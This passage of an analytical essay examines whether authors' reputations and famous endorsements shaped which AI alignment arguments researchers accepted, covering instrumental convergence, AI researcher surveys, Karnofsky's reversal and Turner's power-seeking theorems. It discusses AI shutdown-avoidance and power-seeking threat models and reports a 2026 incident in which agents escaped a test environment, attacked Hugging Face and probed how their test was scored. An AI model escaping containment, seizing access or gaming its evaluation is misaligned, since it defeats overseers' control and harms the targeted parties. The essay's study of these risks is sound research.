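The cases are also connected. Hubinger was a junior author in 2019, commented on a draft of *Simulators* in 2022, and helped bring *the void* to alignment researchers in 2025. In effect, he was using the reputation he had gained from an early success to support other people's work. Because the three succeeded through the same network, they are weaker evidence that the field is open to outsiders than three separate successes would be.

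Even so, the cases show that an author can change how alignment researchers talk and think without being famous, holding a senior post or using a real name. It is still unclear whether someone with no contacts in the field could do the same. A famous name might also have increased the influence of these works. *Simulators* had considerable uptake, but nobody knows how much more it would have had under Bostrom's name.

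### Well-known authors who did less well

If reputation were enough for success, well-known authors' work would reliably do well. Eric Drexler, an engineer famous since the 1980s for his ideas about nanotechnology, published a long report on AI, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom was director. Drexler objected to the habit of imagining advanced AI as a single mind with a goal. He proposed that developers could instead build a wide range of services, each doing a particular job. A company could have one service that designs circuits and another that tests them, neither of which would have a goal. Agents would be one kind of service, which people could build or leave out.

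Drexler's report anticipates janus's argument in some ways, since both authors thought the field had assumed too quickly that powerful AI would be an agent. Drexler had much stronger credentials, but there is less sign that forum users embraced his version. A link to the report on the EA Forum, posted by OllieRodriguez (2019), in *[Link] Reframing Superintelligence*, has a score of 9. No post about the report was among the top 15 in LessWrong's review of that year. In 2022, Drexler posted an essay about a different approach to alignment, *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, which came 151st out of 168.

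The report did get early attention. Rohin Shah published a summary on LessWrong on 8 January 2019, which a wiki entry edited by Pablo (2022) recommends as very clear. Scott Alexander wrote about the report that August, in *Book Review* (2019), and said he was glad to have come across it. Drexler's name may have helped him get this attention. The EA Forum link appeared more than three months after Shah's summary, when many interested readers may already have known about the report. Its low scores show only that attention and a strong reputation didn't bring the report the enthusiasm that *Simulators* received. They aren't enough evidence to establish that his ideas caught on slowly, or that they failed because readers found his arguments weak.

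Two works by Scott Garrabrant allow a closer comparison. He was the senior author on the mesa-optimizer paper and also co-wrote *Thoughts on Human Models*, which warned against building AI systems that learn detailed models of people. Voters in the *2019 Review* ranked the mesa-optimizer series second and *Thoughts on Human Models* far down the list. Garrabrant's name was on both, so it can't account for the difference in ranking.

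The discussion afterwards suggests some reasons. A colleague of Garrabrant's considered it one of the five or so most important posts on AI safety of the past five years. The colleague hadn't written a review because he wasn't an alignment researcher and thought his praise should count for little without detailed arguments. One of the post's authors had been promoting the idea at conferences for a few years without success, and guessed that people lost interest because it came with no alternative plan. Another commenter went through the arguments one by one and found most of them unconvincing. The author then reread the post and decided it had probably failed to explain his real reason. Readers may therefore have rejected a weaker argument than the one he had in mind, and his standing in the field had not led them to work out the stronger one themselves.

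### The essays nobody counted

All these cases involve texts that people still discuss. This creates survivorship bias, because a good essay that nobody read won't appear in the annual reviews or in later citations. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* gives some idea of how many posts stop getting attention.

| LessWrong posts from 2022 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 5,330 | 100% |
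| Received a preliminary vote | 579 | 10.9% |
| Received at least two | 363 | 6.8% |
| Also received a review and reached the final vote | 168 | 3.2% |

A year later, 4,751 posts had received no preliminary votes. Many were probably announcements, questions or links that nobody meant to be lasting, and others may have been weak. Nobody has checked how many were as well argued as *Simulators*, or how many of their authors were unknown. Another 195 posts had enough votes to go forward, but nobody reviewed them. An author with friends on the site is more likely to get a review.

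Unknown authors can have a few famous successes even if well-known authors have a very large advantage. Suppose well-known authors write 50 good essays and 40% of them become influential, while unknown authors write 1,000 equally good ones and only 2% do. Each group then has 20 influential essays. Someone who looked only at those 40 essays would find that unknown authors wrote half of them and might conclude that reputation made no difference, even though it made an essay 20 times as likely to become influential. These numbers are invented, and finding the real ones would require counting the good essays that failed.

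Failures by well-known authors are also easier to find. Drexler's 151st place is on record because his post got enough votes and reviews to reach the final vote. The same essay by an unknown author might have received no votes, and nobody would now think of it as an example. As a result, famous authors seem to fail more often, relative to unknown ones, than they really do.

A fair count of influential essays would also classify authors by their reputation when they published. Success makes authors well known, so using their current reputation makes reputation seem more important than it is. For example, someone listing the field's influential essays today may count Hubinger among the established names and forget that he was a junior researcher when he wrote the paper that made him one.

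LessWrong could carry out such a count. Its staff could draw a random sample of the 4,751 posts, remove the names and ask researchers who hadn't seen them to grade the arguments alongside some of the finalists. This would take a lot of reading, because if one neglected post in a hundred was as good as a typical finalist, a sample of 300 would contain only about three of them, with a 5% chance of containing none. The staff could then compare how well known the good neglected posts' authors and the finalists' authors had been. This would still miss people who had a good idea but never posted it because they expected nobody to read it.

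## Did endorsements by famous scientists change which arguments researchers took seriously?

A famous scientist can lend their reputation to someone else's argument. Instrumental convergence is a useful example because increasingly prominent authors have presented it since 2008. If researchers took it seriously only after a more eminent person repeated it, that person's reputation probably mattered. But some of these authors also improved the argument, and AI systems changed a great deal over the same period.

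### One argument, five authors

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist at a small company in Palo Alto, wrote the first full version. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. He reasoned that a system that pursues goals would benefit from improving itself. To do that well, it would need to be clear about its goals, so it would come to represent them as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. It would then protect that function, protect itself and collect resources, because all of these help it reach its goals. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, Omohundro based this reasoning on John von Neumann's work in microeconomics.

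Bostrom named the idea "instrumental convergence" in 2012 and took it to a general audience in *Superintelligence*. His claim was more modest than Omohundro's, which was about drives in systems of any design. Bostrom argued that some means are useful for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He separated this from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. The case for danger depends on both ideas, because a machine that collected resources would be less worrying if intelligence reliably came with good goals. These changes improved the argument, but Bostrom was also an Oxford philosopher whose book was published by the university's press, so we can't tell from the book's success whether the better argument or the better-known name mattered more.

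Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, so machine-learning researchers already knew his name. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he explained the argument with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. If there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90% to 100%.

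The example made the argument easier to remember, but Russell's main addition was a possible remedy he had developed with colleagues at Berkeley. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that a plan is worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

| What the robot does | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Carries out the plan and prevents interference | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
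| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Lets the owner decide whether to switch it off | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

A robot that wants what its owner wants, and knows it might be wrong about what that is, has a reason to leave its off switch alone. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by letting the owner decide, and it would lose something if the owner might switch it off by mistake. Russell had therefore identified a condition under which the argument fails, at least for shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved theorems about when agents seek power, but this kind of work has never been as well known as the coffee robot.

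Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were even more eminent. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks, and Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024. When they began warning publicly about extinction in 2023, both repeated Omohundro's point from fifteen years earlier that gaining control is a useful step towards almost any goal. Hinton's more original point was that many copies of a digital network can share what each learns, which people can't do. That is a reason to expect AI to become very capable, but it does little to explain why a capable system would resist shutdown. Bengio worries most about agency, meaning systems that act instead of only answering, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He has since worked on AI that would make predictions without pursuing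 goals of its own.

Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell supplied most of the reasoning for instrumental convergence, while Hinton and Bengio mainly supplied authority. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero, as Field notes. When Russell described the coffee robot to him in a public exchange in 2019, LeCun answered that designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. A researcher who wanted to defer to Turing Award winners would have had to choose between them, perhaps by looking at the arguments.

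### What followed the endorsements of *Superintelligence*

In August 2014, Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates wrote the following January that he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were unconcerned, and he later recommended the book too. Sam Altman, who would soon co-found OpenAI, praised it on his blog. All three told people that the book was worth reading, but their short endorsements didn't explain instrumental convergence. Anyone who then read the book would have found the explanation there.

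Funding soon followed the endorsements. In January 2015, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology, and that summer the institute announced grants to 37 research projects. In December, Musk and Altman were among the founders of OpenAI. An argument can gain influence this way, through funders and colleagues, even if most researchers don't find it convincing. A university scientist could accept a grant to make AI more reliable without having a view on whether a superintelligent machine would resist shutdown.

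Thousands of people, including many leading AI researchers, signed an open letter that the institute published in January 2015. They called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, but the letter didn't mention extinction, so signing it didn't mean endorsing Bostrom's argument. Some prominent researchers openly dismissed the worry. Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at Baidu, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Musk was famous for cars and rockets, and machine-learning researchers had no particular reason to treat him as an expert on their subject.

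It is hard to measure how much these endorsements changed researchers' opinions, because the best series of surveys began in 2016, after the endorsements.

### May 2023

Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. At the end of the month, he and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

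The Center for AI Safety explains on the page for its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to overcome this obstacle. The statement is one sentence long and gives no reason to think that AI could cause extinction. This suits its purpose, because people who expect a catastrophe for different reasons can all sign it. For example, a signatory might be thinking of engineered viruses and have no opinion about instrumental convergence.

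An endorsement can lead researchers to express more concern publicly without changing their private opinions. A researcher who privately gave extinction a 10% chance in 2022 might have kept quiet for fear of looking foolish, then felt able to say so once a Turing Award winner had voiced a similar concern. To find out whether private opinions changed, we need anonymous survey answers from before and after the endorsement.

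### Three surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked much the same questions of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 survey, which took place about fourteen months after the previous one. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main figures from that survey.

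| | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment (median) | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| The same (mean) | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Want society to give safety research more priority | 69% | 70% | 72% |
| Year by which machines are as likely as not to outdo people at every task | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |

Hinton's departure and the extinction statement both came between the first two rounds, but so did OpenAI's releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. If researchers' estimates of the risk had risen in 2023, nobody could have said whether Hinton or ChatGPT was responsible. But their estimates hardly changed, which makes the confounder less of a problem, because anyone who thinks the endorsements had a large effect must explain what cancelled it out. Perhaps some researchers tried ChatGPT, noticed its mistakes and became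 less worried, though researchers also forecast human-level AI 13 years sooner than before.

The comparison isn't precise enough to rule out a modest effect, because 149 people answered this version of the question in 2022, compared with 1,321 in 2023. Allowing for chance, the true change in the mean could be anywhere from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 4. However, answers to a broader question, which had more respondents in both years, show no sign of an increase. When asked about the long-run effects of human-level AI, 48% of researchers in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, compared with 38% in 2023.

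The 48% figure comes from before Hinton left Google, when many researchers were already privately giving substantial odds to a disaster. This fits the idea that the 2023 endorsements mostly made an existing worry easier to talk about.

Support for safety research changed at a different time, rising from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and barely moving since. Nearly all of the increase therefore came before Hinton and Bengio spoke out. Russell's book came out during that period, but AI also advanced and safety research grew substantially, so the survey can't show that Russell was responsible.

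In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about one specific argument, the intelligence explosion. It holds that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in every round was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct, despite seven years of new books, famous supporters and better AI systems.

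In 2023, researchers also judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to gain power, the trait that instrumental convergence predicts most directly, was the only one that the median researcher considered less likely than not. So five months after the extinction statement, most researchers who answered did not expect the argument's main prediction to come true by 2043, although some may have expected it to come true later.

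The same survey included a summary of Russell's account of the alignment problem, in which an advanced system gives you exactly what you ask for instead of what you want. About 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they generally didn't consider it more valuable to work on at present. Nobody saw the same summary under a different name, so we can't tell whether Russell's reputation affected these ratings. The profession was evidently still divided after the endorsements, since about 55% thought that concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

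### Why the median doubled by December 2024

Researchers' answers changed less than the jump in the median from 5% to 10% suggests, although the jump looks like a delayed response to Hinton and Bengio. People asked for a probability tend to pick round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so a median can double when a few people change their answers. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, already gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. In 2024, 51% did so when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

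The increase may have occurred without any change of mind, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10% and those who still replied may have been more worried than those who stopped. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 round, Paul Christiano considered what would happen if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. The true share giving at least a 10% chance of disaster would then be about 20%, not the reported 40%. A much weaker bias could explain the change in 2024. If 45% of researchers held this view and were only 1.3 times as likely as others to reply, they would make up about 51% of the replies.

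Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics two months before the survey, and OpenAI had recently released models that solved much harder problems by reasoning at length. The surveys are also widely read. Grace mentions in *FAQ* that the first one was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Some 2024 respondents had probably seen headlines about the previous round and may have adjusted their answers towards its figures, so the survey may have partly measured deference to its own earlier results.

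The change, whatever its cause, didn't extend to policy. In 2024, about 34% of researchers said slower progress in AI would make them most optimistic, almost the same as the 35% in 2023, although the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance in a survey and still worry more about something else.

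### Accepting a conclusion without knowing the argument

If famous scientists spread the conclusion that AI could be dangerous without explaining why, many researchers should agree with it but know little about the reasons. Field's survey of 111 AI experts is the best evidence on this. Most of the experts were academics who had published at NeurIPS, and about 9% were safety researchers.

| Concept | Experts who knew it well or fairly well |
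|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (giving AI the goals people would have if they were wiser and better informed) | 8% |

Field writes in his summary that only 21% of participants had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results about another 16% knew a little about it. The remaining 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and among academics this figure was 70%. The last two figures probably underestimate unfamiliarity in machine learning as a whole, because Field recruited some safety researchers from a fellowship on the subject.

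Yet 51% of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, a claim close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Even if everybody who knew the concept reasonably well agreed, about 30% of the experts must have agreed without knowing it well.

These people may have accepted the conclusion from Hinton, a newspaper or a film. They may also have worked it out for themselves without knowing the argument's name, since it takes no special vocabulary to see that a robot can't fetch coffee if it's switched off. Field didn't ask where people's beliefs had come from or why they held them, so his figures are consistent with widespread deference but don't prove it. It would have helped to ask everyone who agreed with the prediction for a one-sentence reason.

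Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly with expecting self-preservation drives (0.17). People familiar with it were also more likely to reject the claim that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, and this correlation was stronger (−0.30 with agreement). Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't encountered the research. It's also plausible that they haven't encountered it because they are sceptical, since someone who already finds the danger silly has little reason to learn the terms. The sceptical superforecasters spent 80 hours on the question and still disagreed, which is strong evidence that explanation alone would not remove the disagreement.

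Field's results also show how little a general statement of concern can commit a person to. Of the experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Those experts could have signed a short statement about taking the risk seriously while still thinking it was generally overstated.

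People's workplaces seem to matter as well. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Both groups had heard the same warnings from Hinton and Bengio. The company researchers may have seen more powerful systems, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join those companies.

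### Does it matter who gives the warning?

There seems to be no published experiment in which AI researchers read the same warning under different names. Field's randomly assigned readings each had a different author, and Kestin and Soares used only one speaker. Their audience would also be a poor substitute for researchers, because its average estimate of the risk before the Harvard talk was about 51%, compared with 16% for the AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023.

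AI Impacts could test the effect of a famous name in its next survey. It could randomly assign respondents to three groups and give one a short explanation of instrumental convergence signed by Hinton, another the same explanation unsigned, and the third nothing. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of Hinton's name, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of the argument. Estimates of extinction risk have a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, so each group would need about 520 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 points. The total of 1,560 is slightly below the 1,580 usable respondents AI Impacts had in 2024. The survey could also end by asking everyone to explain the argument, to see whether Hinton's name made people read it more or less carefully.

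Politicians sometimes admit that they rely on who is speaking. In September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in her annual speech that if the people developing the technology are clear, Europe should be too. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports her remark alongside a poll for Politico in six Western countries, which suggested that the public considers researchers' warnings genuine. Such deference is reasonable for someone who can't assess the technology, but it makes political attention a poor measure of whether an argument has become more convincing.

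### The summer of 2026

The warnings of 2026 came with new evidence. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. They were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could beat it.

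In this incident, real systems took harmful steps that nobody had requested, because those steps would help with their task. Omohundro could only reason about such behaviour in 2008. But the incident supports only part of his argument. Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with very different goals. These agents all had much the same goal, and they didn't attack Hugging Face to stop anyone from switching them off. The incident is therefore good evidence that capable agents will sometimes seek access and information they aren't supposed to have, but weaker evidence that they will generally try to survive.

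More famous people also began to speak out, or spoke more strongly. More than 1,250 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It warned that the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow AI development deliberately, and asked the US government to help. Signatories who gave their reasons in Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* mostly talked about speed. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI pointed to AI's recent achievements in software and mathematics, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, thought society might not be ready for the rate of progress. Someone can support the letter for these reasons without believing that AI systems will seek power.

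On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models. Altman agreed. Much of the response was about whether the plan would work. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought it didn't go far enough, because companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Neither objection is about the reasons for expecting AI to be dangerous, so Amodei's essay seems to have changed what people were arguing about more than it tested those reasons.

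Some of that month's endorsements were little more than a number. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, Evan Hubinger, the first author of the mesa-optimizer paper and now a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The same week, Hinton told the BBC that 10% didn't seem an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Hinton had given similar figures before, so he wasn't simply copying Hubinger. But by his own account the number doesn't come from a method that anybody could check, even though a reader might count the two estimates as independent findings.

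In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Coxon admitted that he found it very difficult to convey specific scenarios, according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). The incidents and the famous names had not persuaded Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on extreme risks. He says in the same article that the arguments are unsound and help AI companies recruit a certain kind of person.

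The incidents may account for most of the change in public debate. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, says people who expect disaster seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. Hinton already had his Nobel Prize for nearly all of that time, and Yudkowsky and Soares had published their book, but their fears reached a wide public only after the attack on Hugging Face. This is a journalist's impression, though, and the attack might have received less attention if famous scientists hadn't spent three years telling people what to look out for.

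There is little evidence yet about how researchers responded. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in early October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, compared with the 34% who preferred slower progress in December 2024. The two figures are hard to compare because Cybernews asked a different question of a different group, and its sample has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Another 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Even after the attack by OpenAI's agents, most saw the greatest dangers in how people would use AI and in its effects on society.

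## What happens when a prominent figure changes position or leaves a laboratory?

Hinton left Google to warn about AI, a technology he had spent his career building. People tend to take notice when someone argues against their own former position or the company that paid them. This can be sensible, because such a speaker usually gives something up, and readers infer that only strong reasons would have moved them. But a dramatic exit can also bring a large audience to someone whose reasons are no better than anyone else's.

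### Why a reversal can count for more than steady support

Suppose a critic of an idea would look foolish defending it. He might switch sides 20% of the time if he found strong reasons for the idea, but only 1% of the time if he found weak ones. When we learn that he has switched, the odds that he found strong reasons go up by a factor of 20. A long-time supporter will nearly always go on supporting the idea, so we learn little from hearing him again.

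| Who speaks for the idea | Chance of doing so with strong reasons | Chance with weak reasons | Odds of strong reasons multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-time supporter | 98% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Critic who loses by switching | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| Critic who gains by switching | 50% | 25% | 2 |

These percentages are invented, but the last row matters most for public figures. A reversal may bring interviews and a book contract, or it may suit a new employer. Someone who joins an AI company and then decides that the risks are smaller has an obvious motive for the change. But they may have seen better evidence inside the company, or taken the job because they had already changed their mind, so the timing alone doesn't discredit them.

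Even when a reversal hurts the person who makes it, it shows only that the reasons seemed strong to that person. If 1% of critics with weak reasons to switch do so anyway, about ten out of 1,000 will switch, and journalists will interview those ten and ignore the other 990.

*Conversion messages and attitude change* (2019), by Benjamin Lyons, Kathleen Hall Jamieson and colleagues, tested whether converts are more persuasive. It used messages by Mark Lynas, an environmentalist who campaigned against genetically modified crops before coming to support them. According to a press release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, people who heard him set out his old beliefs and then refute them changed their attitudes more than people who heard a straightforward argument for the crops. The effect seemed to come from how strong people thought the argument was, not from how credible they found Lynas.

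This is a problem for the theory that converts persuade because they have made a sacrifice. When Lynas explained his old view, he also answered objections that his listeners might still have held, and an author who had never changed sides could do the same. But the finance reviewers thought more highly of identical tables when they saw Vernon Smith's name, and a conversion story might likewise make an argument seem stronger without improving it. A cleaner test would present the same objections and answers in two versions, one beginning with "I used to believe" and the other with "some people believe".

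In *Re-Routing Persuasion*, Conlin, Kumble and colleagues tested conversion messages on American adults who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine. The messages improved attitudes to vaccination more than one-sided messages did, but did not directly reduce resistance to getting vaccinated. Neither experiment involved alignment, where people who change their minds have often written down why.

### Karnofsky and the missing experts

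Before he worked on AI, Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In a post on its blog, GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was a good use of donations. So he already believed the danger was real when he later changed his mind about whether it made sense to spend money on it.

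The institute's supporters knew that he wanted to hear from experts. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn quoted a Google developer who had told other AI developers that they really should listen to Yudkowsky, but one such endorsement was evidently not enough.

Karnofsky's main technical objection in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) was that the institute pictured advanced AI as an agent that acts on its own, when developers could build a tool instead. Route-planning software is a tool in this sense, because it shows you the best route and leaves you to drive. He also thought the institute had achieved little and had few impressive endorsements, and he rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of preventing catastrophe would make the institute the best charity.

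Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's director, read a draft of Holden Karnofsky's critique of the institute. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or that the institute had not yet answered them clearly in writing. A LessWrong user called the critique excellent and, in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, proposed discussing each objection separately. People inside the field thus took a detailed attack seriously, though Karnofsky's role as an adviser to donors may have helped.

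Four years later, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had been wrong about several things. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, is unusually frank about how much he had relied on other people. Until 2012, the institute's lack of endorsements from relevant experts had mattered more to him than any other fact about it. He assumed that computer scientists had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state, and guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of them.

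He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly seemed to have no concrete reasons to dismiss the institute's concerns, and to be either uninterested or afraid of looking unserious.

Karnofsky's views changed most after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been saying without much success, though Bostrom put it more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it got a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem with aligning AI's values. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms convincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 confirmed his view that there were no unstated counterarguments.

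This is about the closest case on record of one reader meeting the same argument under two names. By Karnofsky's own account, the reasoning had changed much less than the reception. He had hypothesized that experts were keeping good objections to themselves, and a widely discussed book should have drawn those objections out. He also read the criticisms and judged them himself, so it would be unfair to conclude that he simply followed the crowd.

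Karnofsky also had reasons unrelated to endorsements. He learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools and that people would struggle to see how either worked, which directly answered his technical objection. He also said openly that he had become more deferential to the effective altruism community, because his growing respect for it made him more inclined to assume that its members had thought their arguments through.

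Karnofsky concluded that no academic field could claim expertise on the risks from AI, and that the silence of computer scientists had always been weak evidence. He planned to give more weight in future to arguments that people in effective altruism were taking seriously. Admitting such a large mistake can hurt someone whose job is to give advice. But Musk had already put money into the subject by 2016, so Karnofsky was joining a cause that was gaining support.

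Karnofsky's change of mind had practical effects because Open Philanthropy deliberately gave a few people major influence over its causes and grants. In 2015, it examined the Future of Life Institute's call for research proposals and decided to help fund it. In 2016, Karnofsky argued that AI risk was an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy. Donors gave more than $100 million across all causes that year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, according to a talk it recorded (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In 2017, it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI.

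Forum users who later deferred to Karnofsky may not have known how his view had developed. Anyone who treats his support and the favourable reception of *Superintelligence* as two separate reasons to worry is counting some of the evidence twice.

### Turner's theorem and his warning about it

Alex Turner, who wrote as TurnTrout about LessWrong's display of names and scores, changed his position in the opposite direction. In 2021, he and his colleagues presented a mathematical version of instrumental convergence at NeurIPS. The result impressed people because earlier arguments had been informal and because a theorem's truth doesn't depend on the fame of the person citing it.

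The theorem describes a simplified world with a limited number of states, in which the agent can see everything. A reward function gives each state a score. An optimal agent acts to collect the highest total score, perhaps counting later rewards less than earlier ones.

Turner explains the idea with a small example in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are worlds of this kind). An agent can take candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug, and it keeps whatever it chooses. Suppose the agent cares mostly about the long run, and we pick each outcome's score at random between 0 and 1. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be best, so waiting is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions.

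Now let the candy stand for being switched off, and put 99 outcomes behind the other choice instead of two. Only 1% of reward functions would make switching off the best option. Turner defines power as the score an agent can expect if it acts optimally, averaged over reward functions. With n options to choose from, that average is

n / (n + 1).

An agent stuck with the candy averages 1/2, while one that can still choose between two outcomes averages 2/3. Waiting therefore increases its power.

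Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, summarise the 2021 result as showing that most reward functions favour staying alive and keeping options open in worlds the agent can fully observe. "Most" refers to possible reward functions, not to AI systems that anyone is likely to build. The 2021 paper warned that its results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

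On 16 May 2023, Turner added a much stronger warning to his forum post. He still thought its narrow technical claims were correct, but he called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" and expected it to mislead researchers. The theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In real training, Turner argued, reward mainly determines how strongly each experience changes the network. A network trained on some reward does not necessarily end up with that reward as its goal, so the share of reward functions that favour power is weak evidence about the share of trained networks that would seek it.

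*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) gives an example of how such counting can fail. Researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. Almost every possible rule that gets those 992 right would get most other sums wrong, yet the network learned to add, so training evidently doesn't pick at random among the rules that fit. Turner said he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power, and called himself an expert on irrelevant counting arguments because he had written two papers of them.

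Turner did not withdraw the proof, and he still worried about states misusing AI, companies automating decisions under competitive pressure, and people deliberately giving AI agents large projects. His view of the second paper, written with Prasad Tadepalli, changed more gradually. In it, they dropped the assumption that agents act optimally and showed that similar tendencies appear whenever a decision-making process can be pointed at many different goals. Turner at first thought this result had a chance of applying to realistic training, but by 2024 he included it among the counting arguments he considered irrelevant.

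Turner's reversal is a fairly good example of someone changing position against their own interests, since he was criticising years of his own work. He also had a newer research programme that he found more exciting, which may have made the old one easier to give up. But readers don't need to guess at his motives, because he gave a technical reason that they can check.

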